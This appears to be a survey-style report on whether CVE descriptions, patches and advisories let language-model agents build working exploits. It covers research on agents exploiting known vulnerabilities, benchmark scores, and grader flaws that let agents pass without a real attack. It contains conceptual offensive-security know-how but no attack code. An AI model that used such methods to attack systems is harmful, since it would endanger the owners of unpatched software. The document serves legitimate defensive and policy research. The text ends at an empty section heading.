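# Whether descriptive attack explanations let a language model reconstruct working exploits

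## From a description to a working exploit

Language models learn about computer security from the same public text that people do, including vendors' notices, analyses of past attacks, competition reports and a lot of ready-made attack code. A developer who wants a model to help defenders without helping attackers can use a training-data filter, which removes chosen documents, passages or tasks before training. One design removes the attack code and keeps the prose, but a capable model might be able to write the missing code from the prose.

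### One flaw and its paperwork

Suppose a program displays picture files, each containing a caption preceded by a number that gives the caption's length. The program reads the number and copies that many bytes into memory without checking that the caption is that long. Anyone who makes a file whose number doesn't match its caption's length can get the program to read or write memory it shouldn't. The mistake is common enough that MITRE, an American non-profit, lists it as *CWE-130* in its catalogue of software weaknesses. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software behind many websites, is an example. A server that received a false length replied with parts of its own memory, which could include private keys.

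The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software misbehave. An exploit is a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as running the attacker's code or obtaining higher privileges on the machine. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that only shows that an outsider can reach the vulnerability, often just by crashing the program. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, says that a PoC "is not yet an exploit", although it proves that its author has found the bug, understands what triggers it and can trigger it on demand. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), however, uses PoC for working attacks on web applications.

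When the maintainers learn of the flaw, they write a patch, in this case a line that compares the stated length with the bytes left in the file. Comparing the old and new programs gives a patch diff, the list of what changed. The vendor or a vulnerability database publishes an advisory, a notice of the flaw, its severity and its fix. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue and a short text, the CVE description. Later, a researcher may publish a root-cause analysis, which explains the programming mistake, or a writeup, which narrates how someone found a flaw or solved a competition challenge. Security firms write detection rules, patterns that scanners use to recognise an attack in network traffic or in a file. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the catalogue had more than 337,000 entries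 in March 2026, with about 248 new ones a day.

Once the flaw is published, it is called an N-day (or one-day). It is publicly known but still exploitable on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not know about yet. Patching can be slow. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed almost two months after its disclosure.

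### Locating, triggering, weaponising

Locating the bug in the picture program means finding the unchecked copy among what may be thousands of functions. Triggering it means building a file that passes every earlier check for malformed pictures and makes the copy go wrong on demand. Weaponising it means turning that misbehaviour into something useful to the attacker. This usually involves primitives, which are small, dependable abilities such as reading or overwriting a chosen spot in memory. The attacker also has to get round defences like address randomisation, which moves a program's memory around so that its layout is hard to predict.

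Researchers divide this chain into slightly different stages. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) grade 16 abilities in five tiers: running the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining primitives inside the target's protective sandbox, gaining them outside it, and taking control. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system of agents, which are language models that run tools such as a shell and use the results to try again. These agents first reproduce the flaw, then look for primitives, then assemble them into an attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives the agent an input that already demonstrates the vulnerability, so the agent only has to turn it into a working exploit.

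Agents trigger flaws far more often than they turn them into working exploits. Wijayadi and colleagues gave agents the compiled program before and after a patch, with no source code or description, for 100 real vulnerabilities. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered the right flaw in 88% of tasks and completed an exploit in 20%. An agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered the right flaw in 64% but completed no exploits. Lee and Brumley saw a similar drop on 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, where the agents had the patch and the source code. The eight public models routinely reached the faulty code and often crashed the engine, but only one managed to run code of its choice, on a single bug. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then unreleased, did so on 18, which shows that the size of the drop depends on the model. Still, causing a crash is much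 easier than carrying out an attack, so a paper that counts crashes as successes doesn't show whether a model can attack someone.

For the picture program, the public documents would cover the chain roughly like this:

| Document | Locating | Triggering | Weaponising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE description | Product and usually the kind of flaw, sometimes the component | Little, unless it mentions the caption length | The worst outcome, without the way there |
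| Patch diff | The changed lines, often among unrelated changes | The condition a bad file violates, but no route to it | Almost nothing |
| Root-cause analysis | The faulty code and why it is wrong | The condition in words, often with the route | Sometimes a discussion of what an attacker could gain |
| Detection rule | A hint: which field of the file to look at | What a bad file looks like | Little, unless the rule targets one particular exploit |
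| Crash input | The faulty code, after a run in a debugger | Everything | A starting point |
| Full exploit | Everything | Everything | Everything, for the versions its author had in mind |

CVE descriptions vary a lot in detail because the rules require little. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a summary with enough information to identify the vulnerability and tell it from similar ones, and they allow software to generate the text from other fields of the record. They also require at least one public reference. An agent with a browser can follow that link to a fuller document, which can give it details that a model that saw only the description in training would lack.

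Of these documents, only the full exploit contains much about weaponising. A model that produces a working exploit from an advisory must fill that gap by experimenting on the target or using techniques it learned from other bugs. Those techniques tend to work on new bugs because they depend at least as much on the operating system and its defences as on the individual flaw.

### Why a filter would keep the prose

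Defenders also work from descriptions. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by the security firm Errata Security, describes how its author had to write detection rules for an intrusion-prevention product after the discoverers of the Windows flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish any details. Without details or a PoC to work from, the author and colleagues compared the patched code with the old code, built their own PoC and wrote the rules from that. This example supports keeping descriptions, but it also shows a defender who needed a triggering input, which a strict filter would remove.

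Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, caution more generally that deleting dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge in fields with both harmful and legitimate uses, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. In their experiments, mainly in biology, models that retained more hazardous knowledge also tended to decline hazardous questions more selectively. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs), and their method assumes that the model stays on its provider's servers, where outsiders cannot alter it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still argues for filtering because, although classifiers have trouble with dual-use text, safeguards added after training are not yet robust enough to rely on instead.

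Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly half of disclosed CVEs had either no working PoC or one that third parties could not reproduce. For many of those flaws, filtering out attack code would remove little and leave the descriptions in place.

### The claim, open-book and closed-book

Descriptive material is text that explains an attack without including a runnable one. Operational material is code, commands or inputs that carry out an attack when run. An experiment can test the worry about keeping descriptive material by checking whether a model given only that material produces working exploits, and does so more often than the same model without it. The comparison is needed because some agents find flaws without any description, and a model may remember a published exploit from training, either of which could be mistaken for reconstruction.

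A model can be supplied with descriptions in two ways. In the open-book version, it can read the description while it works, either in the prompt or in a document it can open. In the closed-book version, it has only what it learned in training, and the question is whether reading thousands of descriptions taught it to write exploits, including exploits for flaws it never read about. The closed-book test costs far more because it needs two models trained on different text, while the open-book test needs only one model, run with and without the documents.

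The term "closed-book" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which tested a language model on factual questions with nothing to consult. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between answering with and without a source to filtered models. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that might bear on biological weapons, and had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, but did well when the prompt included the abstract. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, and an advisory does not contain the exploit in that way. The result shows that filtered models can read and use what they are given, but not whether they could work out how to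 turn an advisory into a working exploit.

Most experiments on exploits are open-book, meaning that the model gets a description of the vulnerability in its prompt. One example is a 2024 test of GPT-4 on fifteen published vulnerabilities. A training-data filter affects closed-book ability, which depends on what the model learned in training. An open-book success by an unfiltered model is therefore only weak evidence about a filter. It shows that the description was enough when combined with everything else the model had learned, which a filter would change. But an attacker can still find an advisory on the web and paste it into a filtered model's prompt, so the most informative experiment would be an open-book test comparing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

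### Exploits from patches in 2008

People worried that public fixes help attackers long before language models existed. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that compares the unpatched and patched versions of a program and produces an attacking input from the difference. It builds on the observation that programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check, and that the check shows where the flaw is and which inputs are dangerous. In the picture program, a file that fails the new length check is very likely an attack on the old version.

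Write P for the old program, P′ for the new one and φ for a safety policy, a rule that labels each run safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

The system compared the two versions and listed the new checks. For each check, it derived a formula, the weakest precondition, describing the inputs that reach the check and fail it. A constraint solver then looked for an input that satisfied the formula, and a monitor ran the old program on that input to see whether it broke the policy. The hard part was deciding how many routes through the program the formula should cover. A formula built from one recorded run is small, but inputs that follow that route may never fail the check, while a formula covering every route can exhaust the solver's memory. Two of the five Microsoft programs in the study required a formula that followed a recorded run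 for the first part of the route and covered all the routes from there on.

The system found an attacking input for all five flaws. Each took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the time to compare versions. At the time, Windows Update needed about a day for 80% of machines to check for a new patch. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws. But they counted any input that broke the safety policy as an exploit, including one that only caused a crash. Three of the inputs at first only crashed the program, and the researchers gained control by repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to match. A fourth input read protected files on a web server, and the fifth froze the machine. The method also covered only patches that add a check, so it would have failed if the patch had instead set aside more memory for the caption.

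Errata Security wrote its post in reply to this paper and was unimpressed. It counted five steps in making an exploit from a patch and said the paper's system automated one, finding values that make the changed code fail, which is usually the quickest. In the author's experience, the hardest step was getting a file or network packet to the right function, and turning the bug into code execution could take days. The objection is partly right, because where the system worked from a recorded run, the researchers had supplied an ordinary input, such as a logged web request, that already got at least part of the way to the changed code. Still, the input that read protected files did what an attacker would want, which is hard to reconcile with the post's claim that these were not working exploits.

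Dawn Song, one of the 2008 researchers, also co-wrote *CyberBinGym*, which tests language models on the same problem. The patch still helps. Wijayadi and colleagues found that, on 20 of the tasks, Codex completed exploits for two without the patched program and five with it.

The 2008 system worked on compiled programs and did not use advisories written in English. For years afterwards, tools remained mostly unable to work from prose. Zhao and colleagues report that most earlier tools for attacking web applications required the vulnerable code, few could use a patch diff and none could start from a description alone. ExploitGen, a 2023 system that Chen and colleagues discuss, did start from descriptions, but these omitted so much that its designers added rule-based parsers to expand them into templates first.

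## GPT-4 and fifteen published vulnerabilities

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, short public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities and had it attack working copies of the software. It exploited 13 of them, or 87%. Without the descriptions, it exploited one, or 7%. Much of the later argument about whether descriptions are dangerous stems from these two results.

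### The experiment

All 15 flaws were in open-source software, mostly web applications. Several allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, or SQL injection, in which text typed into a form reaches the database as a command. The rest included flaws in a Python library and in a tool for managing containers, the sealed-off environments in which many companies run software.

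The agent was 91 lines of code and gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. It had five tries at each flaw and was counted as successful if any one worked. Single tries succeeded only about 40% of the time.

With the same descriptions and tools, GPT-3.5 and several open-weight models exploited none of the vulnerabilities. Two common vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none. GPT-4's success therefore depended as much on its training as on the descriptions, so a developer can't label a document safe or dangerous without considering which model will read it.

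The researchers kept only flaws they could reproduce themselves. One reason they gave for dropping others was that the CVE description left out too much. That choice makes sense for an experiment, but it biases the sample towards flaws with informative descriptions, so the 87% success rate probably overstates what GPT-4 could have done with a typical CVE entry.

### Did the description give more than a location?

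The researchers concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, which would mean that the description mainly tells the agent where to look. But without a description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases and exploited only one of those five.

If a description gave only the flaw's location, an agent that found the flaw by itself should have done about as well as one that had read the description. At a success rate of 87%, it would have exploited four of the five flaws it found. It exploited fewer, which suggests that the description also helped with triggering the flaw.

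The evidence for this is thin, though. GPT-4 got credit for identifying a flaw if it did so in any of its five tries. Suppose it found each of the five flaws in only one of those tries. It would then have had one chance to exploit each, and even with a description, a single try worked about 40% of the time. At that rate, it would exploit two flaws on average, and one or none about a third of the time. An agent that has to search for the flaw also has less room left to attack it. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 would try several forms of one attack without going back to consider another kind.

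A CVE description of a web flaw often names the vulnerable page, the input field and the type of attack, which gives the location and much of the trigger. Weaponising the flaw may then take little extra work, because a command that reaches the database can already read it. In the picture program from the previous section, by contrast, an attacker who can trigger the bug still has to turn corrupted memory into control of the machine. Web flaws are therefore close to the easiest case for reconstructing an exploit from prose, and a result on 15 vulnerabilities, most of them web flaws, is weak evidence about browsers or operating systems.

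### The case that GPT-4 looked the answers up

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) reported finding public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Since the agent could search the web, he argued, it was probably fetching exploits and adapting them. He saw this as useful automation, not as a sign of a new ability to write exploits.

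Rohlf also objected to the size of the sample, when researchers report thousands of CVEs a year, and to the secrecy around it. The researchers had published neither their code nor the agent's outputs, and they offered the prompts only on request, because OpenAI had asked them not to release them. It was also unclear to him whether the agent could read the vulnerable program's code. (Later experiments supply source code or patches on purpose.)

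The researchers' main protection against copying was that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended on 6 November 2023, so the model could not have memorised exploits for them. Both of GPT-4's failures were in this group, which means it exploited nine of the 11 newer flaws, or 82%.

The dates rule out memory, but the agent could still have found the exploits through a search engine, so Rohlf's objection holds on that point. Searching is also another possible explanation for the drop to 7%. An agent without a description doesn't know what to search for, so the description may have served partly as a search term. In that case, the experiment shows that a description leads to an exploit when the exploit is already online, and filtering training data cannot change that.

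Looking up public exploits cannot explain all of GPT-4's successes. It exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so he found none for at least two of its successes. One of those may have been ACIDRain, an attack on the databases behind online shops that has no CVE number. Academics described it in 2017, early enough for the description to have been in GPT-4's training data. The agent still had to write and run a program that exploited a timing flaw in a shop's checkout.

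Rohlf tried the cleaner test on one flaw, giving GPT-4 the CVE description and no way to search. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a system detail that the public exploits contained. This illustrates how one missing fact can stop a reconstruction, but it is a single case, and Rohlf doesn't mention giving the model a machine where it could have found the detail by trial and error.

### Teams of agents with no description

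Much of the same Illinois group soon tested how far a better agent could get without a description of the vulnerability. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built a system called HPTSA. A planning agent explores a website and decides what to try. A manager then sends in specialist agents, each equipped for one kind of attack, and passes on information from earlier attempts. This design addresses GPT-4's tendency to persist with a failing approach, because the planner can try something else when a specialist fails.

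They tested it on 14 web vulnerabilities published after GPT-4's training data ended, and checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up online. Here "zero-day" means that the agent knew nothing about the flaw, although each one was already public. The team exploited 42% within five tries, and 18% of single tries succeeded. (*AutoPentest* (2025) quotes an earlier figure for the same system, 53% of 15 flaws.)

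Zhu and colleagues report that, over five tries, the team did 2.0 times as well as a lone GPT-4 agent without the description, and a lone agent with the description did up to 1.8 times as well as the team. That works out at roughly 21% for the lone agent without the description, 42% for the team and 76% for the lone agent with it. Working as a team made up more than a third of the difference between the lone agent's results with and without the description.

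The 76% figure is also some of the better evidence against Rohlf's explanation, since the flaws were too new to have been in the model's training data. The evidence would be stronger if the paper made clear that the ban on searching applied to the lone agent as well as the team.

The team failed at two attacks that were easy for anyone who knew where to send them. A description can supply that location when exploration can't. One attack targeted a flaw in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system. The flaw depends on an address that appears neither on the website nor in the public documentation, and the team never found it. The original GPT-4 agent, which had the description and a search engine, had exploited the same flaw, and Rohlf thought the exploit amounted to a single web request. The other attack was an SQL injection on a page with no visible input fields.

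Each specialist also had five or six documents from the web about its type of attack, none of which described the particular flaw being tested. When Zhu and colleagues removed these documents, the success rate for single tries fell by a factor of 2.1, while the rate over five tries fell by only 20%. General material about attacks therefore helped, even though the model had presumably read plenty of it in training. The paper doesn't separate explanations from worked examples, so the documents may have included attack code, and the result can't be credited to prose alone.

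### CVE-Bench

A sample of 14 or 15 flaws was too small to settle much. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws in web applications, all rated critical and published between May and mid-June 2024. Reproducing each one took a person between five and 24 hours. In the one-day setting the agent gets the official description of the flaw, and in the zero-day setting it gets only the application and its instructions. An automatic grader checks for any of eight outcomes, such as a stolen database table, an unauthorised administrator login or a website that no longer responds.

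In the first results, an agent designed for hacking competitions and running GPT-4o exploited only one of the 40 flaws (2.5%) within five tries when given the description. The best agent managed 13%, according to the paper's introduction. (Its results section gives 25% for the same setting, but later summaries use the lower figure.) These scores are far below the previous year's 87%, but the tests are not directly comparable. The newer one used only critical flaws, a different model, a limit of 30 steps and a grader in place of human judgement.

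The description also seemed to matter much less. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without it, because the grading accepts any successful attack, whether or not it uses the described flaw. Zhu and colleagues found that AutoGPT sometimes broke in through an easier flaw. In a payroll application, for example, the CVE description pointed to one page, but the agent got in through the login form. A description can lead an agent to try a harder flaw than it would have chosen, so a benchmark graded this way understates how much the text helps with the flaw it describes.

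CVE-Bench's grader had worse problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of several agent tests, reduced the benchmark's overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. As Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *CyberEvolver*, the original grader for one type of SQL injection looked for a certain command in the database logs without checking that the database had run it. In another task, an agent could pass by contacting a server itself instead of making the web application do so. Version 2.0 fixed these faults, but Fan and colleagues then found that routine start-up changes by the blogging software WordPress could count as a successful attack.

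### Later scores, with and without the description

Newer models score far higher. In December 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published CVE-Bench results of 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4, 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 50.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. These results show that models have become more capable, but CAISI doesn't report separate scores for each setting, so they can't be used to measure how much descriptions help.

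Even the rise needs careful interpretation, because the agent and the grader can evidently change a model's score by a factor of two. Fan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3.1 on the corrected version 2.1 with a simple agent, and single tries succeeded 17% of the time with the description and 13% without.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87% with no description and no source code. Both figures are average success rates for a single try. By coincidence, GPT-4 had also reached 87% on its own 15 flaws, but it needed descriptions and five tries. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks and used version 1.0, which still had the faulty graders, so the true scores may be lower. Its security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward. Still, a strong agent can now locate most flaws in easy web targets without help, so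 withholding descriptions from it would achieve little.

Fan and colleagues provide the best data on the effect of the description itself, having run the same agents in both settings with internet access blocked. They compared a fixed agent with CyberEvolver, which diagnoses its failures and rewrites its own instructions and notes before trying again. Each agent had up to 16 tries per flaw. The table gives the share of the 40 flaws exploited, so each flaw counts for 2.5 percentage points.

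| Model | Fixed agent, no description | Fixed agent, description | CyberEvolver, no description | CyberEvolver, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% → 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

In the DeepSeek row, the arrow marks the rise from the fixed agent's 15.0% to CyberEvolver's 25.0%.

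The description raised the number of flaws the fixed agent exploited by 71% to 88%, depending on the model, and none of that increase came from looking up exploits. For CyberEvolver, the benefit was about half as large on average, and with Qwen3 it disappeared. An agent that learns from its failures can apparently work out some of the description's information on its own.

This experiment's weakness is that the models may have been trained on the published exploits, since the vulnerabilities became public in mid-2024 and all four models came out in July 2025 or later. A description could then help by prompting a model to reproduce an exploit from its training data. The original GPT-4 experiment had a different weakness. Most of its vulnerabilities were too new to be in GPT-4's training data, but the agent could search for them.

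By late 2026, CVE-Bench was no longer the test developers emphasized most. OpenAI still reported a CVE-Bench score for GPT-5.6 in June, according to the security company MindFort. But when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it highlighted a score of 100% on ExploitBench, the set of browser-engine bugs on which most models had stalled after causing a crash. The table of security results in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* omits CVE-Bench but includes a newer edition of ExploitBench, dated June to August 2026, on which the model scored 39%. The newer bugs may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the older ones.

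## What patches and source code add to an advisory

For open-source software, the patch and the rest of the code are public along with the CVE description, so an attacker can usually read all three. Several experiments have measured how much the patch and code help a model that already has the description.

### Web flaws at three stages of disclosure

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 100 vulnerabilities in web applications written in PHP, a common language for websites. They gave each model information in the order it comes out, starting with only the CVE description, then adding the patch, and then adding the full source files that the patch had changed. The models wrote attacks without using tools, and the researchers ran them by hand on a copy of the application. They counted a flaw as exploited only if all three of a model's attempts worked,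 a much stricter rule than the one used for GPT-4 in 2024, which required one success in five tries.

Both models exploited 8% of the flaws from the description alone. The last two rows of this table show the results after the researchers studied the failures and gave the models more help.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
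| Description, patch and the files it changed | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch and every relevant function | 38% | 54% |
| The same, with guided prompts and feedback | 68% | 72% |

The eight descriptions that sufficed were unusually informative. Three explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five clearly identified the cause, for example by naming the vulnerable component and parameter, and the application had no further defence. A filter that looks for attack code would probably let most of these texts through, although they leave a model little to work out.

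Most failures came from missing information. Even with the patch and the changed files, the models often lacked what the researchers call navigation context, which is the route from a page that any visitor can open to the faulty code, including the conditions a request must meet. This context was missing in 81% of GPT-4o's failures and 86% of DeepSeek-R1's. The models also lacked some information about the flaw itself, such as how the application changes an attacker's input before using it, in 61% and 67% of failures, respectively. Errata Security considered finding the route the hardest step, and it can require files that the patch doesn't change.

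Even when the files contained everything necessary, GPT-4o overlooked relevant code about a quarter of the time. When it found the code, it failed to work out a suitable input or route about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did only slightly better.

The guided prompts in the last row split the work into about nine steps, gave worked examples for some of them and returned feedback on failed attempts. Some feedback showed what the application had done to the attack input, and some showed how far the request had got through the code. GPT-4o gained 30 percentage points from these prompts and DeepSeek-R1 gained 18.

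But people supplied a lot of that help. The researchers picked out the relevant functions by hand, ran the failed attacks and judged whether the inputs had worked. The worked examples also included attack inputs and ways around common defences, which a filter would class as operational material. The 68% and 72% success rates therefore show what a model can do with a description, the source code, some attack examples and an expert's assistance, not with a description alone.

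The grading was also generous for SQL injection, where an attack could count as successful if it provoked a database error without reading or changing any data.

The flaws date from 2017 to 2024, so the models may have seen exploits for some of them in training. When Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving the models only a CVE number, the resulting attacks didn't match the real flaws. That makes recall from the number alone unlikely, but a description is much more likely to prompt it. However, the official US vulnerability database and a public exploit archive together accepted 23 of the generated PoCs, which suggests that those PoCs weren't already in their collections.

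### CyberGym

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *CyberGym*, testing agents on 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. These are memory errors like the one in the picture program, found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source software to find crashes. In the main task, the agent gets a short description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, typically more than a thousand files. It can submit inputs to the running program, see what happens and try again.

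CyberGym requires an input that triggers the flaw, not a full exploit. The grader runs the input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program. Both versions are built with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The unpatched version must crash and the patched one must not, which is essentially the condition Brumley's group used in 2008. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, accordingly uses CyberGym to measure how well models reproduce flaws, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym to measure how well they produce full exploits.

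Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, running in a coding agent called OpenHands, with four levels of information, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What it adds | Flaws triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code before the fix | 3.5% |
| 1 | Description | 9.4% |
| 2 | Crash trace | 13.1% |
| 3 | Patch and patched source code | 17.1% |

A crash trace lists the functions, files and line numbers a program was working through when it crashed. Adding the description multiplied the success rate by 2.7, and then adding the trace and patch together multiplied it by another 1.8. The one- or two-sentence description helped this agent more than either the trace or the patch, though they might have helped more if they had been added first.

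However, the descriptions were more informative than a typical CVE entry. GPT-4.1 wrote them by rewording developers' patch messages, and the researchers excluded any flaw whose message didn't give its approximate location and cause. The descriptions had a median length of only 24 words, but they contained much of what a root-cause analysis would.

With all of this information, the agent still failed on five flaws out of six. Input length was one of the main obstacles. At the main level, GPT-4.1 triggered 44% of the flaws for which OSS-Fuzz had found a crashing input of fewer than ten bytes. When that input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for two thirds of the flaws, the rate was about 6% or lower. Longer inputs usually belong to more complicated file formats, which have more checks to pass.

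The best systems in the paper scored about 20% at the main level. Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 17.9% of all the flaws, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort triggered 22.0% of a 300-flaw sample. By July 2026, a Microsoft system had a reported score of 96%. These scores are hard to compare because the setups differ. The agent in *Feyospace-v1* had no fixed limit on its number of turns, while Wang and colleagues stopped theirs after 100, and the *Feyospace-v1* comparison takes the scores of closed models from their developers. But most of a rise from 20% to 96% must reflect better models and agents. A patch can add little to the score of a system that already triggers nearly every flaw, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much patches help the strongest systems.

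Some of the rise could come from models having seen the flaws in training. Wang and colleagues compared four models' success on flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the second figure was based on only eight successes. The newest flaw in the benchmark became public in April 2025, so the benchmark may have no flaws disclosed after the training data ended for a model trained in 2026.

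### A patch without an advisory

Patches usually come out before the text that explains them. In *Pocevolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with a patch on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had fixed 97.1% of these flaws before the CVE entry appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. An attacker who watches for patches can therefore start before the CVE entry is published. A training-data filter that removed every advisory would still leave these patches in place, since they look like any other code change.

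Tran and colleagues tested whether models could produce working PoCs without the advisory. For 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, they supplied the patch, the developer's message and access to the package's code and documentation. With plain prompting, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 19.5% of the flaws and Qwen3.7-Plus on 77.9%. The researchers' own system, which has the model diagnose its failures and rewrite its prompt, raised these rates to 28.4% and 85.3%, a much smaller gain than came from switching models. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the system cost about 12 cents per flaw.

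PoCGen, an earlier tool that combines a language model with automatic program analysis, more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's success rate, to 48.4%. With Qwen3.7-Plus it reached only 64.2%, less than plain prompting, so a tool that helps a weak model can evidently make a strong one less successful.

The high scores may partly reflect exploits the models memorized in training. All 190 flaws come from SecBench.js, a 2023 collection that includes working exploits. Tran and colleagues argue that recall would have helped each method equally, which would keep the comparison between methods fair. But recall could still have raised the 77.9% itself, and it could have skewed the comparison between models because the newer model may have seen more of the exploits.

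A patch can also contain more than the code fix. The developer's message may name the type of flaw, and about 30% of the CVE patches that Tran and colleagues examined included test files. These tests check that a flaw stays fixed, so they may contain an input that triggers it. In *CVE-Genie*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) withheld the advisory for a flaw in a Python library, and their agent worked out a PoC from the test in the patch. A filter that treats all patches as descriptive material would therefore keep some operational material.

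### What trial and error adds

CVE-Genie, built by Ullah and colleagues, is a team of agents that starts from a CVE number. It collects the public documents, installs the vulnerable software, and writes an exploit and a test to check whether the exploit worked. Other agents criticise the results and send work back. Running on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. All 841 became public after those models' training data ended, so the models could not have recalled the exploits from training.

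The agents could, however, read any PoC in the advisory. Ullah and colleagues report that 49% of all the flaws and 46% of the successes had no published PoC, so the success rate was roughly 48% without one and 54% with one. This surprisingly small difference is some of the best evidence that removing exploits from what an agent reads doesn't stop it from making new ones. But the flaws with and without PoCs may have differed in other ways, and for some types the PoC was crucial. The agents reproduced every authentication bypass that came with a PoC but only 36% of those without. Without a PoC, they reproduced none of the command injection flaws, which let an attacker make the server run operating-system commands.

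To see which documents mattered, Ullah and colleagues took 15 flaws that the system reproduced reliably with full information, and removed parts of it:

- without the advisory and its PoC, it reproduced 11;
- without the patch, it reproduced 10;
- with only the CVE description, it reproduced nine.

The agents had the source code throughout. With that and the description, they could exploit most of the flaws, though the researchers had deliberately chosen easy ones. Working without the other documents took more time and money. For the flaw in the Python library, the agents needed five minutes and 27 cents with all the documents, but 20 minutes and $4.50 with only the description, after a failed first run. Fifteen cases are too few to show whether the advisory or the patch helped more.

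Removing the feedback lowered the success rate more than removing the documents. With full information but no chance to revise their work, the agents reproduced only five of the 15. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none. These figures cover the whole job, including installing the software and writing the test, so they probably overstate how much feedback contributes to the exploit itself. In an earlier trial, only three of 16 valid exploits had needed the critic's comments to work, mostly to correct minor faults. The comments rarely helped when an agent had misunderstood the task.

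*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Cve2PoC, a system that works from a CVE description and the vulnerable code. It writes a plan of attack, turns the plan into code and runs it. If the attempt fails, the system decides whether the code or the plan was wrong, then either makes a small correction to the code or writes a new plan.

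Using DeepSeek-V3.2, Cve2PoC succeeded on 82.9% of 387 JavaScript flaws from SecBench.js and 54.3% of 230 Go, JavaScript and Python flaws from PatchEval. On SecBench.js, replacing the diagnosis with a fixed number of plain retries cut the success rate to 59.7%, and removing the planning stage cut it to 53.7%. All three versions used the same model and descriptions, so how the agent used its attempts changed the success rate by up to 29 percentage points. An experiment that gives a model one attempt at each advisory will underestimate what an attacker with a good agent could do.

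The headline figures are less reliable than these differences. Cve2PoC's PoCs print a message when they succeed, and the system checks the output for that message or other signs before asking a language model to judge unclear cases. Liu and colleagues say that a valid PoC should fail on the patched version, but their three checks don't include running it there. A PoC could print its success message without attacking the right flaw. The SecBench.js flaws are also old enough that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data may include the published exploits.

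### Generated exploits that don't work

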